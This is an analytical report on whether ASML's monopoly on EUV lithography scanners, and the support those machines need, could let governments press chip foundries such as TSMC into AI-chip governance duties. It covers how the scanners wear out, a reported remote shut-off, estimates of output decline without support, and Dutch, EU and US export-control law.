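# ASML's EUV monopoly as indirect leverage over chip foundries

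## EUV machines, foundries and the idea of indirect pressure

ASML is a Dutch company that builds lithography machines, which chipmakers use to print circuits onto silicon. It is the only company that makes machines that print with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light. The most advanced processors, including the AI chips that Nvidia and AMD design, come from factories that use EUV machines. Most of those factories belong to foundries, companies that manufacture chips to other firms' designs. The largest foundry is TSMC of Taiwan.

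ASML supports its machines for as long as they run, providing foundries with engineers, spare parts, software, diagnostics and upgrades. One idea in AI governance is to make this support conditional. A government that wants a foundry to screen the buyers of AI chips, or to report how many it makes, may have authority over ASML but not over the foundry. It could allow ASML to support foundries that accept the duty and bar it from supporting those that refuse.

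*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) made a general case for working through hardware that does not depend on ASML. It argued that data, algorithms and trained models are too easily copied to control well, whereas chips are physical objects. Large AI computing sites are hard to hide, a seller can keep chips from a particular user, regulators can count computing power, and a few firms dominate several steps of the supply chain, including EUV lithography. The paper offered its policies as illustrations, and its co-authors differed widely over which of them would be desirable. The risks it listed included evasion and decoupling, in which the targets of a control build their own supply chain. Whoever holds a narrow point in a supply chain could cut off the firms that depend on it, but cannot necessarily decide what firms further along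 do with their products, and that power is doubtful in ASML's case.

### From a design to a data centre

An AI chip starts as a set of computer files made by a designer such as Nvidia, which owns no chip factories. A reticle shop, often a department of the foundry, turns the files into reticles, which are plates that each carry the pattern for all or part of one layer of the chip.

The foundry then builds the chip on a silicon wafer, layer by layer. For each layer, it deposits a film of material, coats the wafer with light-sensitive photoresist, prints the pattern, bakes and develops the resist, etches away what the pattern leaves exposed, sometimes bombards the wafer with ions to tune its electrical properties, and strips off the remaining resist. According to the *Strategic report* in ASML's annual report for 2025, turning a bare wafer into a finished chip can take up to six months and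 hundreds of steps.

Meanwhile, a memory maker produces high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it in quantity. A packager joins the processor dies (the individual pieces cut from the wafer) to the memory stacks, a step called advanced packaging, and TSMC does most of this work itself. A server builder mounts the packaged chips on boards and in racks. The final buyer is typically a cloud company or an AI developer, which may rent the chips to customers that neither the designer nor the foundry has dealt with.

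EUV machines are used at two points along this route, the foundry and the memory factory. Both steps come before the chip is tested, joined to its memory or put into a server.

### What a lithography scanner does

A scanner is a projector that shrinks its picture. It sends light through a reticle, or reflects it off one, and focuses the image onto the wafer. It then moves the wafer slightly and repeats the process until copies of the pattern cover the surface. Each printing of a layer on a wafer is called an exposure pass, and an advanced chip needs many.

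How fine a pattern the scanner can print follows from a short formula, the Rayleigh criterion:

CD = k1 × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the smallest feature the machine can print, and λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how well the optics gather and focus light, and k1 covers the gains a chipmaker can make by tuning the optics and the process. Shorter wavelengths and larger apertures give smaller features.

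Immersion DUV scanners, the older kind, use deep-ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and keep a thin layer of water between lens and wafer, which raises the aperture. EUV scanners use light of 13.5 nanometres, about a fourteenth as long. The gain in resolution is much less than fourteenfold because EUV optics have a much smaller aperture than an immersion lens. EUV scanners are also harder to build because air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and steer the light with mirrors.

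To print features below its natural limit, an immersion DUV scanner has to split one layer into several exposures, each with its own reticle and extra processing in between. An EUV scanner can often print the same layer in a single exposure, which ASML says reduces the number of reticles and process steps and improves the yield of working chips. A chipmaker without EUV can therefore print some of these smaller features with repeated immersion exposures, but this takes longer and causes more defects. DUV scanners still print most layers in microchips, and foundries with EUV reserve it for the most intricate ones. These foundries need both kinds of machine, and Nikon of Japan also sells immersion DUV scanners, but not EUV ones.

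High-NA EUV, the next step, keeps the same wavelength but raises the numerical aperture from 0.33 to 0.55. If k1 is unchanged, the formula gives a smallest feature 40 per cent smaller. Chipmakers can therefore print some layers in one pass that would take two or three on a standard EUV scanner. The High-NA machines are slower for now. ASML rates its newest model at 175 wafers an hour, compared with 220 for its current standard EUV model.

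ASML expected in its annual report that High-NA machines would start supporting volume production in 2027, but its customers plan to use them later. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026), Intel plans to use them for its 14A process in 2028, Samsung for memory in the same year and for processors later, and TSMC only by 2030 or 2031. For some years, therefore, any leverage over TSMC, the largest maker of AI processors, will depend on the standard 0.33 NA machines.

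### One supplier and a handful of owners

Only one firm supplies EUV scanners, partly because they took so long to develop. ASML introduced its EUV platform in 2013 and shipped the first system meant for high-volume manufacturing in 2018. High-NA took almost ten more years, partly in parallel. ASML spent €4.7 billion on research and development in 2025. Nikon and Canon, its Japanese competitors in older kinds of lithography, never brought an EUV scanner to market.

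The other part is the supplier network. ASML buys from about 5,100 companies, and a few are as hard to replace as ASML. Casteels (2026), in *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*, points to the optics, which come from Zeiss in Germany, and the light source, which an ASML division builds in San Diego. A rival would have to reproduce these as well as the rest of the machine.

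Economists measure this kind of concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which is the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and ten equal suppliers score 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same concentration. US competition agencies consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. Akimitsu (2026), in the single-author preprint *Artificial Intelligence*, applied the index to each layer of the AI supply chain.

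| Layer | Index, per Akimitsu | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge lithography | 10,000 | 1 |
| Advanced packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7 |
| Use of frontier AI models | about 1,150 | 9 |

Akimitsu also argues that the danger at such a chokepoint is losing the input altogether. A higher price would matter little, since each input is a small share of the final product's cost. This fits ASML fairly well, but ASML's market share describes its position with foundries that want to buy a machine, not with those that already own one. ASML estimates that about 95 per cent of the systems it has sold in the past 30 years are still in use. Its leverage over the owners of those machines depends on how much they still need support.

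Few companies own EUV machines. TSMC is ASML's largest customer. Samsung uses EUV both as a foundry and as a memory maker, and Intel uses it for its own processors and its young foundry business. *Lithography systems*, from heise online, lists Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron as ASML's memory customers. SK Hynix and Micron use EUV for DRAM, the type of memory that goes into high-bandwidth stacks. Rapidus, a state-backed Japanese start-up, is the newest and smallest of the group.

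Chinese chipmakers are also large customers, accounting for 23 per cent of ASML's equipment sales in the third quarter of 2026, but export restrictions limit them to older types of machine. Unlike the export controls aimed at China, a threat to withhold EUV support would therefore fall on companies from Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and Japan, all places on good terms with both The Hague and Washington.

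ASML's *Financial performance*, part of its annual report, records sales of 48 EUV systems in 2025, four of them High-NA, and total net sales of €32.7 billion. Service and field options, which cover maintenance and upgrades for machines customers already own, brought in €8.2 billion of that total, or 25.1 per cent. ASML's quarterly statements call this installed-base management. For the second quarter of 2026, ASML (2026) reported net sales of €9.3 billion, including €2.8 billion from the installed base.

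ASML's revenue rose again in the third quarter, to €11.7 billion, of which €3.3 billion came from the installed base, according to Tom's Hardware. It sold 17 EUV systems for €4.1 billion, or roughly €240 million each. It plans to build about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026, up from 44 in 2025. CNA's *ASML forecasts Q4 sales above expectations on AI chip demand* (2026) reported on 14 October that the company now expects full-year sales of €44 billion to €45 billion.

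The installed-base figure covers older machines as well as EUV, and optional speed upgrades as well as repairs, so it is only an upper limit on what foundries pay for EUV support. It also shows that support provides a quarter or more of ASML's income, which the company would put at risk by withholding support.

### The duties, and the chain that would have to carry them

Proposals for governing AI chips contain many possible obligations. Seven of them could plausibly fall on a foundry.

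| Duty | What the foundry would have to do |
|---|---|
| Customer screening | Check who is ordering AI chips, and on whose behalf, before making them |
| Output reporting | Tell a regulator how many AI chips it made, of which design and for whom |
| Volume caps | Stop at a set number of AI chips in a given period, overall or per customer |
| Unique chip identities | Give every chip an identifier that a registry can record and an inspector can read later |
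| Mandatory security blocks | Make AI chips only from designs that contain a required circuit, such as one that stops the chip from running without a valid licence |
| Location verification | Make only AI chips that can supply evidence of where they are after sale |
| Refusal of unapproved designs | Turn away any AI chip design that a regulator has not cleared |

Sastry and colleagues discuss counterparts to several of these duties, including both an international registry of AI chips and hardware that a regulator could use to enforce rules remotely. The foundry has more control over some duties than others. Screening, reporting and caps apply to the orders it takes. Identities, security blocks and location verification depend on circuits drawn by the chip's designer, and partly on software that someone else loads after the chip leaves the factory.

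For ASML's position to bring about any of these outcomes, four things have to happen in order. First, a government directs ASML to make its support conditional. Second, that support, or the prospect of losing it, affects a foundry. Third, the foundry changes its conduct. Fourth, the finished chips or their recipients differ as a result.

Each link can fail separately. The government may lack the legal power, or a second government with a claim on ASML may object. Losing ASML's support may do too little harm, or do it too slowly, to worry a foundry with skilled engineers and a stock of parts. The foundry may think the threat is a bluff because so many industries would suffer if its output fell, or its own government may forbid it to comply. The foundry may also comply in full and still not achieve the goal, because it cannot control, for example, where a chip goes after two resales. Even if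 each of the four links had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold only about 40% of the time.

Calling ASML a "chokepoint" also tends to hide the difference between controlling who receives a machine and controlling what an existing owner does with it. In 2019, as Casteels recounts, the Dutch government withdrew the export licence for ASML's most advanced machines bound for China. ASML only had to stop those machines from shipping, and nobody had to monitor how a factory behaved afterwards.

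The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, would go further by banning both the sale and the servicing of advanced machines for Chinese chipmakers. It would therefore affect machines already installed. The servicing ban is meant to make factories less able to produce chips of any sort, but it sets no conditions that their owners could meet to have servicing restored.

Pressing foundries to take on chip governance duties would require conditions on how they use EUV machines. A foundry would keep its machines, support and output, but would have to change how it operates. Someone would have to define compliance, check whether the foundry was complying, and be ready to restore support once it did. The conditions would have to be met for as long as the factory runs, unlike a refusal to ship, which takes effect at the border.

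## What happens to an EUV machine when its maker's support stops

A foundry that lost ASML's support would still have its EUV scanners, their installed software and staff who know how to run them. It would no longer receive replacement parts, or help from ASML's engineers with faults its own staff cannot fix. EUV scanners often need both. Even with full support, they were out of service for slightly more than a tenth of the time in 2022, according to the industry website SemiWiki.

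Losing ASML's parts and engineers would probably cut a foundry's output over months, not days. The speed of the decline depends mainly on how many spares the foundry holds and how many worn parts it can restore itself. Foundries have little reason to publish either number.

### What wears out in a working scanner

The light source wears out fastest. A droplet generator melts tin and shoots it through a nozzle in droplets about 30 micrometres across. A carbon-dioxide laser hits 50,000 droplets a second, each of them twice. A weak pulse spreads the droplet into a wider target, then a strong one heats it into a plasma that gives off EUV light. The collector, a curved mirror 65 centimetres across, focuses the light into the rest of the scanner. Every hit also scatters tin, so hydrogen flows through the chamber to keep the mirror clean.

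Technicians have to replace the droplet generator regularly, but published figures for its lifetime vary. WikiChip Fuse's *SEMICON West 2019* (2019) reported from an ASML talk that generators ran for over 1,000 hours, up from about 100 in 2014. A few months later, *EUV Source for Lithography in HVM* (Fomenkov, 2019), an ASML slide deck, put the average in customers' factories at more than 700 hours. The workshop organiser EUV Litho gave 1,500 hours and expected 4,000 within a year. By these figures, a generator in 2019 lasted roughly one to two months of running time. If the forecast came true, one would now last more than five months.

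The collector gradually loses reflectivity, by 0.15 per cent per billion pulses according to Fomenkov's slides. If the source fired continuously at 50,000 pulses a second, that would be about 0.65 per cent a day. By 2021 the loss had fallen to 10 per cent over 200 billion pulses, or about 0.22 per cent a day at the same firing rate, according to Chen in *ASML H2 2021 EUV update at SPIE*, a forum summary of another ASML talk. If the decline stayed linear, a collector that was not replaced would lose about 40 per cent of its reflectivity in six months. The scanner could still print, but it would need longer to give each wafer the same dose of light.

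Replacing a collector used to take most of a week. ASML had cut this to 28 hours by 2019 and designed the next model, the NXE:3400C, so that it would take under eight. That model also let technicians refill the tin without shutting the source down and removed a manual adjustment of the laser beam. ASML made these changes to keep its customers' machines running, but they should also make it easier for a foundry to do the work without ASML.

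All these figures predate the current standard model, the NXE:3800E. *EUV Industrialization* (Maas, Lercel and colleagues, 2023) describes it as having a more powerful laser, a higher droplet frequency and a new system for managing tin. If its collector tolerates the same number of pulses as earlier ones, the higher frequency will wear it out in fewer days.

| Part | What goes wrong | Replacement interval in ASML's talks | Who makes or supplies it |
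|---|---|---|---|
| Droplet generator | Wears out and stops giving a steady stream | 700 to over 1,000 hours in 2019 | ASML |
| Collector mirror | Tin dims it | About 100 billion pulses in 2019; 200 billion in 2021 | ASML |
| Drive laser | Amplifiers or their optics lose power or fail | None given | Trumpf of Germany, through ASML |
| Pellicle, a thin film that shields the reticle | Heat and light degrade it | At least 10,000 wafers in tests | Outside suppliers |
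| Wafer and reticle stages | Clamps and moving parts lose precision | None given | ASML |
| Projection optics | Mirrors heat up and distort the image | None given | Zeiss, through ASML |
| Calibration | Layers drift out of alignment | Continuous correction | ASML's software and the foundry's measurements |
| Software | Faults need fixes, and new processes need new versions | None given | ASML |

The pellicle matters least when ASML's support stops, because outside firms already supply it and a foundry can print without one if it accepts the risk of stray particles on the reticle. In 2019 ASML counted about one such particle per 10,000 exposures.

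Calibration is harder to replace. Chipmakers print successive layers of one chip on different scanners, and the NXE:3800E's specification allows those layers to be misaligned by at most 0.9 nanometres. Software uses measurements of the wafers to correct the scanner's settings for each exposure. ASML's *Annual Report 2025* claims that its scanners could not print the smallest features without this software. ASML sells the software, but the claim is plausible at such tolerances. Installed software would keep working after a cut-off, unless ASML had designed it to expire. The foundry would lose fixes, new versions, and ASML's advice when a correction failed for reasons its own staff did not understand.

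ASML and its customers share the maintenance of EUV machines. ASML stations support engineers near its customers' factories, including specialists who take over the harder EUV faults. It also offers some customers joint service contracts, under which the customer's staff do part of the routine maintenance and have access to their machines' systems. In a 2024 article republished by TechCentral, Bloomberg named TSMC as a customer with this access.

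ASML controls the supply of most spare parts, although foundries can keep their own stocks. It also repairs used parts, and reports that it reuses 90 per cent of the parts returned by customers and its own factories. Some of a foundry's future spares are therefore worn parts that ASML has not yet repaired. A cut-off would stop both deliveries of new parts and repairs of old ones.

### Four things ASML could withhold

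| What ASML withholds | When the foundry's output falls |
|---|---|
| Operation itself, through the reported remote shut-off | At once, if it works as described |
| Parts and engineers | Within weeks or months, as machines fail |
| Upgrades | It does not fall, but within months or years it lags behind what rivals achieve |
| New machines | It does not fall, but growth slows from the date of the next cancelled delivery |

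Upgrades make an existing scanner faster or more precise. In 2025 ASML finished upgrading NXE:3800E machines that it had delivered below full specification, making them 37 per cent faster than the previous model. That April it also demonstrated a 1,000-watt light source, four times as powerful as those its customers used in 2019, which suggests that further gains will follow. A foundry without access to these improvements would keep its present output but need more scanners than its competitors to achieve the same growth. Demand for service and upgrades is rising, and ASML reported that its combined sales of the two grew by 26 per cent in 2025.

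Withholding new machines would not disrupt current production either. It would hurt a foundry that is equipping a new factory or moving to a process with more EUV layers, but would barely affect one that had just received enough scanners for the next two years.

If a government wanted a foundry to start reporting its AI chip output within a quarter, delaying upgrades or deliveries would not work unless the foundry cared a great deal about its plans for later years. Cutting off parts could work that quickly, but it would reduce the foundry's output of all EUV-made chips, including those unrelated to AI.

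### The reported remote shut-off

The claim that ASML can disable a scanner remotely rests on anonymous sources. On 21 May 2024 Bloomberg reported, in an article that TechCentral carried, that ASML and TSMC both had ways to disable EUV scanners if China invaded Taiwan. Two people told Bloomberg that US officials had privately raised the danger of an invasion with Dutch and Taiwanese officials. Two others said that when the Dutch government met ASML about the threat, the company reassured officials that it could disable the machines remotely. They added that the Netherlands had simulated an invasion to assess the risks.

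Bloomberg's sources said that ASML can remotely force a shut-off, which would act as a kill switch, as part of the regular servicing and updates that EUV scanners need. They gave little detail about how this works. They also said that the scanners need such frequent upkeep that they quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts, but did not say how quickly.

ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. The White House National Security Council and the US departments of defence and commerce did not answer Bloomberg's emails. The only named source the article cited in support was Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, who had told CNN in an earlier interview that an invasion would leave TSMC's factories unable to operate. Liu did not mention ASML or a switch in the remarks Bloomberg quoted.

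Other outlets repeated the story without adding a second source. TNW's *Chip wars* (2024) said the shut-off would reportedly work through the software updates that ASML installs during maintenance. ASML also declined to comment to TNW, which said it was uncertain whether the company had this power. The Bangkok Post printed an edited version of Bloomberg's text.

These accounts leave out much of what a government would need to know before relying on the shut-off, including whether the scanner has to be online, whether its owner could block the command, and whether ASML could restart the machine afterwards without damage. They also do not mention a way to slow a scanner down without stopping it. A reversible or partial shut-off would be far more useful for enforcing a duty than a permanent one, because the foundry has to believe that its machines will work again once it complies.

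If the shut-off command does arrive through software updates, a foundry that saw it coming could refuse the updates and disconnect the machine. It would then have to run the machine on old software without support, which is a slower problem. The shut-off would therefore work best without warning, which makes it a poor open threat.

The reported plan also assumed that ASML and TSMC would both want to deny the machines to an invader. Enforcing a chip governance duty would mean using the shut-off against TSMC itself. TSMC's engineers know the scanners well and already have access to their systems, so they would have a better chance than an occupying army of preventing or reversing a shut-off.

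### Two factories that lost their American suppliers

No foundry has lost all support for its EUV scanners. The closest cases are two Chinese memory makers that lost support from American toolmakers, but neither memory maker used EUV.

In October 2018 the US government barred American firms from supplying Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed start-up that was preparing to make DRAM. Engineers from US toolmakers left its new factory, and its Taiwanese technology partner, UMC, stopped working with it. Jinhua's plan for mass production collapsed within months.

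The flash memory maker YMTC was already producing in volume in October 2022, when new US rules restricted support for advanced Chinese chip factories and American toolmakers withdrew their staff from the company. The company kept producing. Four years later it had stockpiled enough of ASML's DUV machines to support three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026).

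Timing is one likely reason for the difference. A new factory needs its suppliers to install the equipment, tune each process step and find out why early wafers fail. Jinhua lost its suppliers and its source of process knowledge before its own staff had learned to do this. YMTC already had a working process, so its staff could concentrate on preserving it. Among EUV owners, a newcomer such as Rapidus or any foundry starting up a new factory would therefore be easier to pressure than an established factory in Taiwan.

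YMTC's survival is weaker evidence about ASML than it appears, because YMTC never had to keep a scanner running without its maker's support. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that American firms such as Applied Materials, Lam and KLA are barred from servicing advanced Chinese factories, while ASML and Tokyo Electron still can. YMTC lost help with deposition, etching and measurement, for which Chinese or Japanese substitutes of varying quality exist. Jinhua's collapse is hard to attribute to any one loss, because it lost several American suppliers and its technology partner at about the same time.

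### How long immersion scanners would last in China

Forecasts of what happens to machines without ASML's support come mainly from the debate over the MATCH Act's proposed ban on servicing in China, and they concern immersion DUV scanners. ChinaTalk reports that some experts, whom it does not name, expect the affected tools to be inoperable within a year. Their estimate covers etching tools as well as lithography. IO+ expects yields to degrade within 12 to 18 months but gives no source for that figure.

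The two forecasts are hard to reconcile, because if the scanners had stopped working after a year, there would be no yields to decline over the following six months. Neither forecast gives a failure rate or a figure for spare parts in stock, or cites a test on a real machine. They are informed guesses at best, and ChinaTalk itself doubts that Chinese factories would come to a halt. On the supply of parts, it concludes that nobody knows how a ban would play out.

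ChinaTalk's main reason for doubt is that the factories could hire the service engineers themselves. ASML and Tokyo Electron hire most of their service staff in China locally, and the industry often uses local subcontractors. These people would still be there if the companies left, and the factories could offer them higher pay. But ASML flies in specialists from the Netherlands for some jobs, and those visits would end.

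This carries over well to EUV. TSMC's own staff already do some of the routine maintenance, and a foundry in Taiwan, South Korea or the United States could try to recruit ASML's local engineers. Specialists who have seen a rare fault on another customer's machine would be much harder to replace, because a foundry on its own would see only the faults in its own fleet. ASML is using what it learned from servicing standard EUV machines to reduce unusually long stoppages on its new High-NA scanners, according to *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end* (van Gerven, 2026).

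ASML's subsidiary Cymer and Japan's Gigaphoton both make the excimer lasers used in immersion scanners. ChinaTalk suggests that Beijing RSLaser could supply them if both companies were barred from delivering. It also describes a busy market in unauthorised parts, some of them made from leaked designs.

Very little of that market would help an EUV owner. Production EUV scanners use ASML's light source. Gigaphoton has worked on a tin-droplet source, but fitting it to ASML's scanners would take a great deal of engineering. A foundry could try to buy mirrors from Zeiss and drive lasers from Trumpf directly, if those suppliers' governments and contracts with ASML allowed it. Pellicles would remain available, as would tin and hydrogen, which are ordinary industrial materials.

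A foundry could also try to make parts itself. ASML's experience with the PAS 5500, a scanner from the early 1990s, suggests that this is possible but slow. About ten years ago ASML started a programme to keep these machines in use until at least 2035. Suppliers had stopped making some of the electronics, and experienced engineers were retiring. ASML had to recover documentation, redesign circuits and reverse-engineer parts of its own product. A foundry would have to do this with a far more complicated machine, and without whatever drawings ASML still has.

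Stockpiling worked for Chinese chipmakers because they had years of warning and ASML could still sell them DUV machines. CXMT, a DRAM maker, built up a reserve, as YMTC did. Few foundries could set aside EUV scanners, because the machines cost too much to stand idle while demand for AI chips is high. Parts are cheaper to store, so a foundry that took a threat seriously could quietly order more droplet generators and collectors than it needed. Every month of public debate about a cut-off would give it more time to prepare.

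Chipmakers can also strip one scanner to repair others. This should work for EUV, especially in large fleets of the same model, and ASML has designed its standard and High-NA scanners to share as many modules as possible. Stripping helps most when a machine fails because of one part, because its other parts still work. It helps less with consumables. A collector from an idle scanner has already lost some reflectivity and will eventually wear out.

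EUV scanners are also less reliable than DUV scanners to begin with. In 2019, according to WikiChip Fuse, DUV machines were available for production about 95 per cent of the time, while the best fifth of EUV machines were available almost 85 per cent of the time and the worst fifth around 70 per cent. Chen's summary gives a range of 75 to 95 per cent for EUV in 2021. Van Gerven reports that the High-NA fleet was at 84 per cent in July 2026, and that ASML aims for 90 per cent by the end of the year and 93 per cent later. Because EUV machines need so much attention from ASML, they would probably deteriorate faster without it than immersion scanners. This gives ASML little extra leverage through High-NA for now, because only ten of those machines were running, at four customers.

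### A fleet of 100 scanners

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the unknown quantities. It assumes that a foundry owns 100 EUV scanners and loses all of ASML's parts and engineers on the same day, but that nobody shuts the scanners off remotely. It also assumes that the foundry replaces the droplet generator and the collector together, as one "source kit".

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
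| Life of a source kit | Two months | Assumption, close to EUV Litho's 1,500 hours for the generator and, if the laser fires three-quarters of the time, to Chen's 46 days for the collector |
| Kits in use on the first day | Evenly spread between new and worn out | Assumption |
| Major breakdowns | 4 per cent of running scanners a month | Assumption |
| Spare modules for major breakdowns | 10 | Assumption |
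| Stripping | Once the modules are gone, one broken scanner supplies the part that repairs another | Assumption |

The results show the share of normal capacity that remains in each of four cases, which differ in how many spare kits the foundry holds and how many worn kits it can restore.

| Case | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 spare kits, none restored | 100% | about 50% | 0% | 0% |
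| 300 spare kits, none restored | 100% | 99% | 93% | 0% |
| 100 spare kits, half of worn kits restored | 100% | 99% | about 50% | about 6% |
| 100 spare kits, all worn kits restored | 100% | 99% | 93% | 83% |

With 100 spare kits and no repairs, the fleet wears out 50 kits a month and the stock lasts two months. After that, 50 scanners stop each month, so half are left after three months and none after four. With 300 spare kits, half are left after seven months and none after eight.

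If the foundry can restore half of its worn kits, it draws only 25 a month from the stock, which lasts four months. After that, half of the scanners that need a new kit get one, and the number of working scanners halves every two months.

If the foundry can restore all of them, only major breakdowns reduce capacity. The ten spare modules cover those breakdowns for the first two and a half months. After that, the foundry loses about 2 per cent of its running scanners a month, because stripping broken scanners for parts gets one of every two running again. Without stripping, capacity would be 87 per cent after six months and 68 per cent after twelve.

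After a year without support, the foundry has between zero and 83 per cent of its capacity, depending almost entirely on whether it can restore its own consumables. ASML's high reuse rate suggests that restoring worn parts is routine for a company with the right drawings, tools and test equipment. TSMC may be able to learn to restore some parts, and a threat to stop supplying them would give it a strong reason to start before the supply stopped.

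The calculation leaves out some effects that would speed up the decline. Repairs would take longer without ASML's specialists, and alignment errors could reduce the yield of scanners that still run. The decline would be slower if generators now last the 4,000 hours that EUV Litho expected. Collectors would then determine how quickly the scanners declined, and the foundry could keep printing at a lower speed with dim collectors. A foundry with 300 spare kits could also ration them, keeping about 58 scanners running for the whole year by idling some of the others from the first day.

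AI chip output also need not fall as much as EUV capacity, because processors for phones and computers use the same scanners and the foundry decides which orders to cut. SemiWiki's figures imply that a wafer needs about 20 EUV layers in a 3-nanometre process and a little over 10 in a 5-nanometre one, so cancelling one 3-nanometre wafer frees enough exposure passes for nearly two 5-nanometre wafers. If AI chips took up less than half of a foundry's exposure passes, the foundry could lose half of its EUV capacity and still make as many AI chips as before by cutting only phone and computer orders.

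## Which governments can order ASML to withhold support

The Netherlands and the United States can each cut off much of what ASML sends to foundries. Dutch officials decide on ASML's export licences, and American officials control the parts that come from the United States. Neither government has a rule that makes ASML's support depend on what a foundry does with its chips. The United States could write one more easily than the Netherlands could, but it needs one less because it can regulate the chips directly.

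### Three legal routes

A government could order ASML to stop supplying a foundry, or get the same result by refusing a licence. It could also grant the licence only if the foundry agrees to conditions, such as screening the buyers of AI chips. Or it could place no restrictions on ASML and instead claim control over the foundry's chips because the tools that made them contain technology from its country.

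| Route | Whom the rule binds | What the foundry faces | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop order | ASML | Loss of support | The Netherlands, through licences; the United States, through American parts and technology |
| Conditional licence | ASML directly, the foundry through its undertaking | Support for as long as it keeps its promises | Both, but conditions about a foundry's chips are untested in Dutch law |
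| Claim on the chips | The foundry and others who handle the chips | Penalties for supplying chips without permission | The United States |

An order to stop ASML's support does not require the foundry to do anything unless the government also announces what would restore the support. A conditional licence does require the foundry to keep an undertaking, but if a foreign foundry breaks it, the government can usually punish the foundry only by withdrawing the licence. Both measures therefore rely on the government's power to cut off support.

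A government that claims jurisdiction over the chips themselves can restrict them even if ASML services every scanner as usual. Washington first used this kind of rule against Huawei in 2020, according to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, from the opinion newsletter amuse on X. The EU has no equivalent, so European governments can influence what a foundry in Taiwan makes only through what ASML and other European suppliers send it.

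### What needs a licence to leave the Netherlands

The EU Dual-Use Regulation of 2021 governs exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. Its control list largely follows the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary export-control regime with 42 members. The list covers lithography machines that use light with a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres, including every EUV scanner. It also covers components specially designed for these machines and software specially designed for using them. A replacement part or software update can therefore need a licence even if the foundry has owned the scanner for years.

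Whether ASML has to apply for that licence depends on the destination. An EU-wide general licence, EU001, lets exporters send most listed items to a few close partners without a separate application. The United States and Japan are among those partners, but Taiwan and South Korea are not.

| Location of the scanner | Main EUV owners there | What ASML needs for listed parts and software |
|---|---|---|
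| Taiwan | TSMC, Micron | An individual licence, or a global one covering repeated shipments |
| South Korea | Samsung, SK Hynix | The same |
| Japan | Rapidus, Micron | EU001 |
| United States | Intel, TSMC | EU001 |
| Ireland | Intel | Nothing, because the goods stay inside the EU |

The Dutch government has the most leverage over the places that make most AI processors and most high-bandwidth memory, and much less over Intel and Rapidus. It can bar an exporter from using EU001 if it suspects that the exporter will not follow the rules, but a foundry's refusal to report its chip output would give it no reason to suspect ASML.

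Labour is harder to control than parts. The regulation covers technical assistance, including repair and maintenance, only when the work relates to weapons of mass destruction or to certain military uses, and routine maintenance at TSMC relates to neither. Many of the engineers also live near the factories they serve, so no export takes place when they repair a scanner with parts already on site. A Dutch cut-off under existing rules would stop deliveries of parts and software first, and the foundry might keep receiving the engineers' help for some time.

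### How The Hague took over control of older scanners

Dutch controls on ASML have so far been aimed at China. A government that already requires an export licence can block a sale without a formal order by taking no action on the licence. In the best-known case, an EUV machine never reached a Chinese customer, although there was no formal order to stop the sale. According to amuse on X, Mike Pompeo, then US secretary of state, raised the sale with Mark Rutte, the Dutch prime minister. The Dutch saw an American intelligence assessment, and the export licence lapsed.

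Controlling DUV exports required new rules because the EU list did not cover most immersion scanners. The Dual-Use Regulation allows a member state to require licences for unlisted items on grounds of public security or human rights. The Netherlands used this power in 2023 to add its own licence requirement for advanced immersion scanners, from the NXT:2000i upwards. The requirement applies to exports to any country outside the EU, although the government wrote it with China in mind.

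In October 2023 the United States went further and restricted two older models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, citing their American parts. *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova*, a Croatian tportal article based on Reuters, reports that ASML struggled to get licences from two governments and that Dutch members of parliament asked what this meant for the country's sovereignty. In September 2024 the Netherlands took over the licensing of both models and adopted the American wording for the relevant lithography rules.

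Techzine's *Dutch government ‘harmonizes’ ASML restrictions with US* says this was not an export ban, because ASML could still apply for a licence. It also says that under Rutte, Dutch policy had differed from American policy only in how freely ASML could carry out maintenance and repairs in China. The 2024 change narrowed that difference. Such controls cover specially designed components and software as well as complete machines, so the Dutch government also gained control over spare parts and updates for the two models.

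The Netherlands already has most of the administrative means to order ASML to withhold support. It receives ASML's licence applications, knows the buyers and can refuse to renew a licence. It has used this licensing system to keep technology out of Chinese factories, but using it against a foundry in Taiwan would raise a different legal question.

### Could a Dutch licence set terms for a foundry's chips?

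An applicant for an individual licence normally has to supply an end-use statement, in which the buyer declares what it will do with the goods. Dutch officials then weigh international obligations, sanctions, foreign and security policy, the intended use and the risk that the goods will be diverted. They can suspend, modify or revoke a licence after granting it.

None of these provisions mentions conditions on the recipient's customers or products, but the regulation does not expressly forbid them. The case for allowing them is that the criteria are broad: officials may take into account all relevant considerations, and a scanner is used to make chips. Few lawyers would say that a foundry's production of processors for a foreign army's weapons programme is irrelevant to the scanner's intended use. An undertaking not to supply named military users would therefore fit the regulation fairly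 well.

The other duties fit less well, because a requirement to report the output of every AI chip, or to refuse designs without a particular security circuit, would apply mainly to civilian products and lawful buyers. Dutch administrative law forbids an authority from using a power for any purpose other than the one the legislature granted it for, and requires the harm a decision causes to be proportionate to its aim. ASML could argue in court that the Dutch government was using export control to regulate the AI industry. The government would reply that advanced AI is a security risk, a much stronger argument in 2026 than when the EU adopted the regulation.

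The outcome is uncertain because no reported Dutch or EU judgment settles the point. A government that wanted a secure legal basis would do better to amend the regulation to name the permitted conditions. The European Parliament and a qualified majority of member states would have to agree, which would probably take several years.

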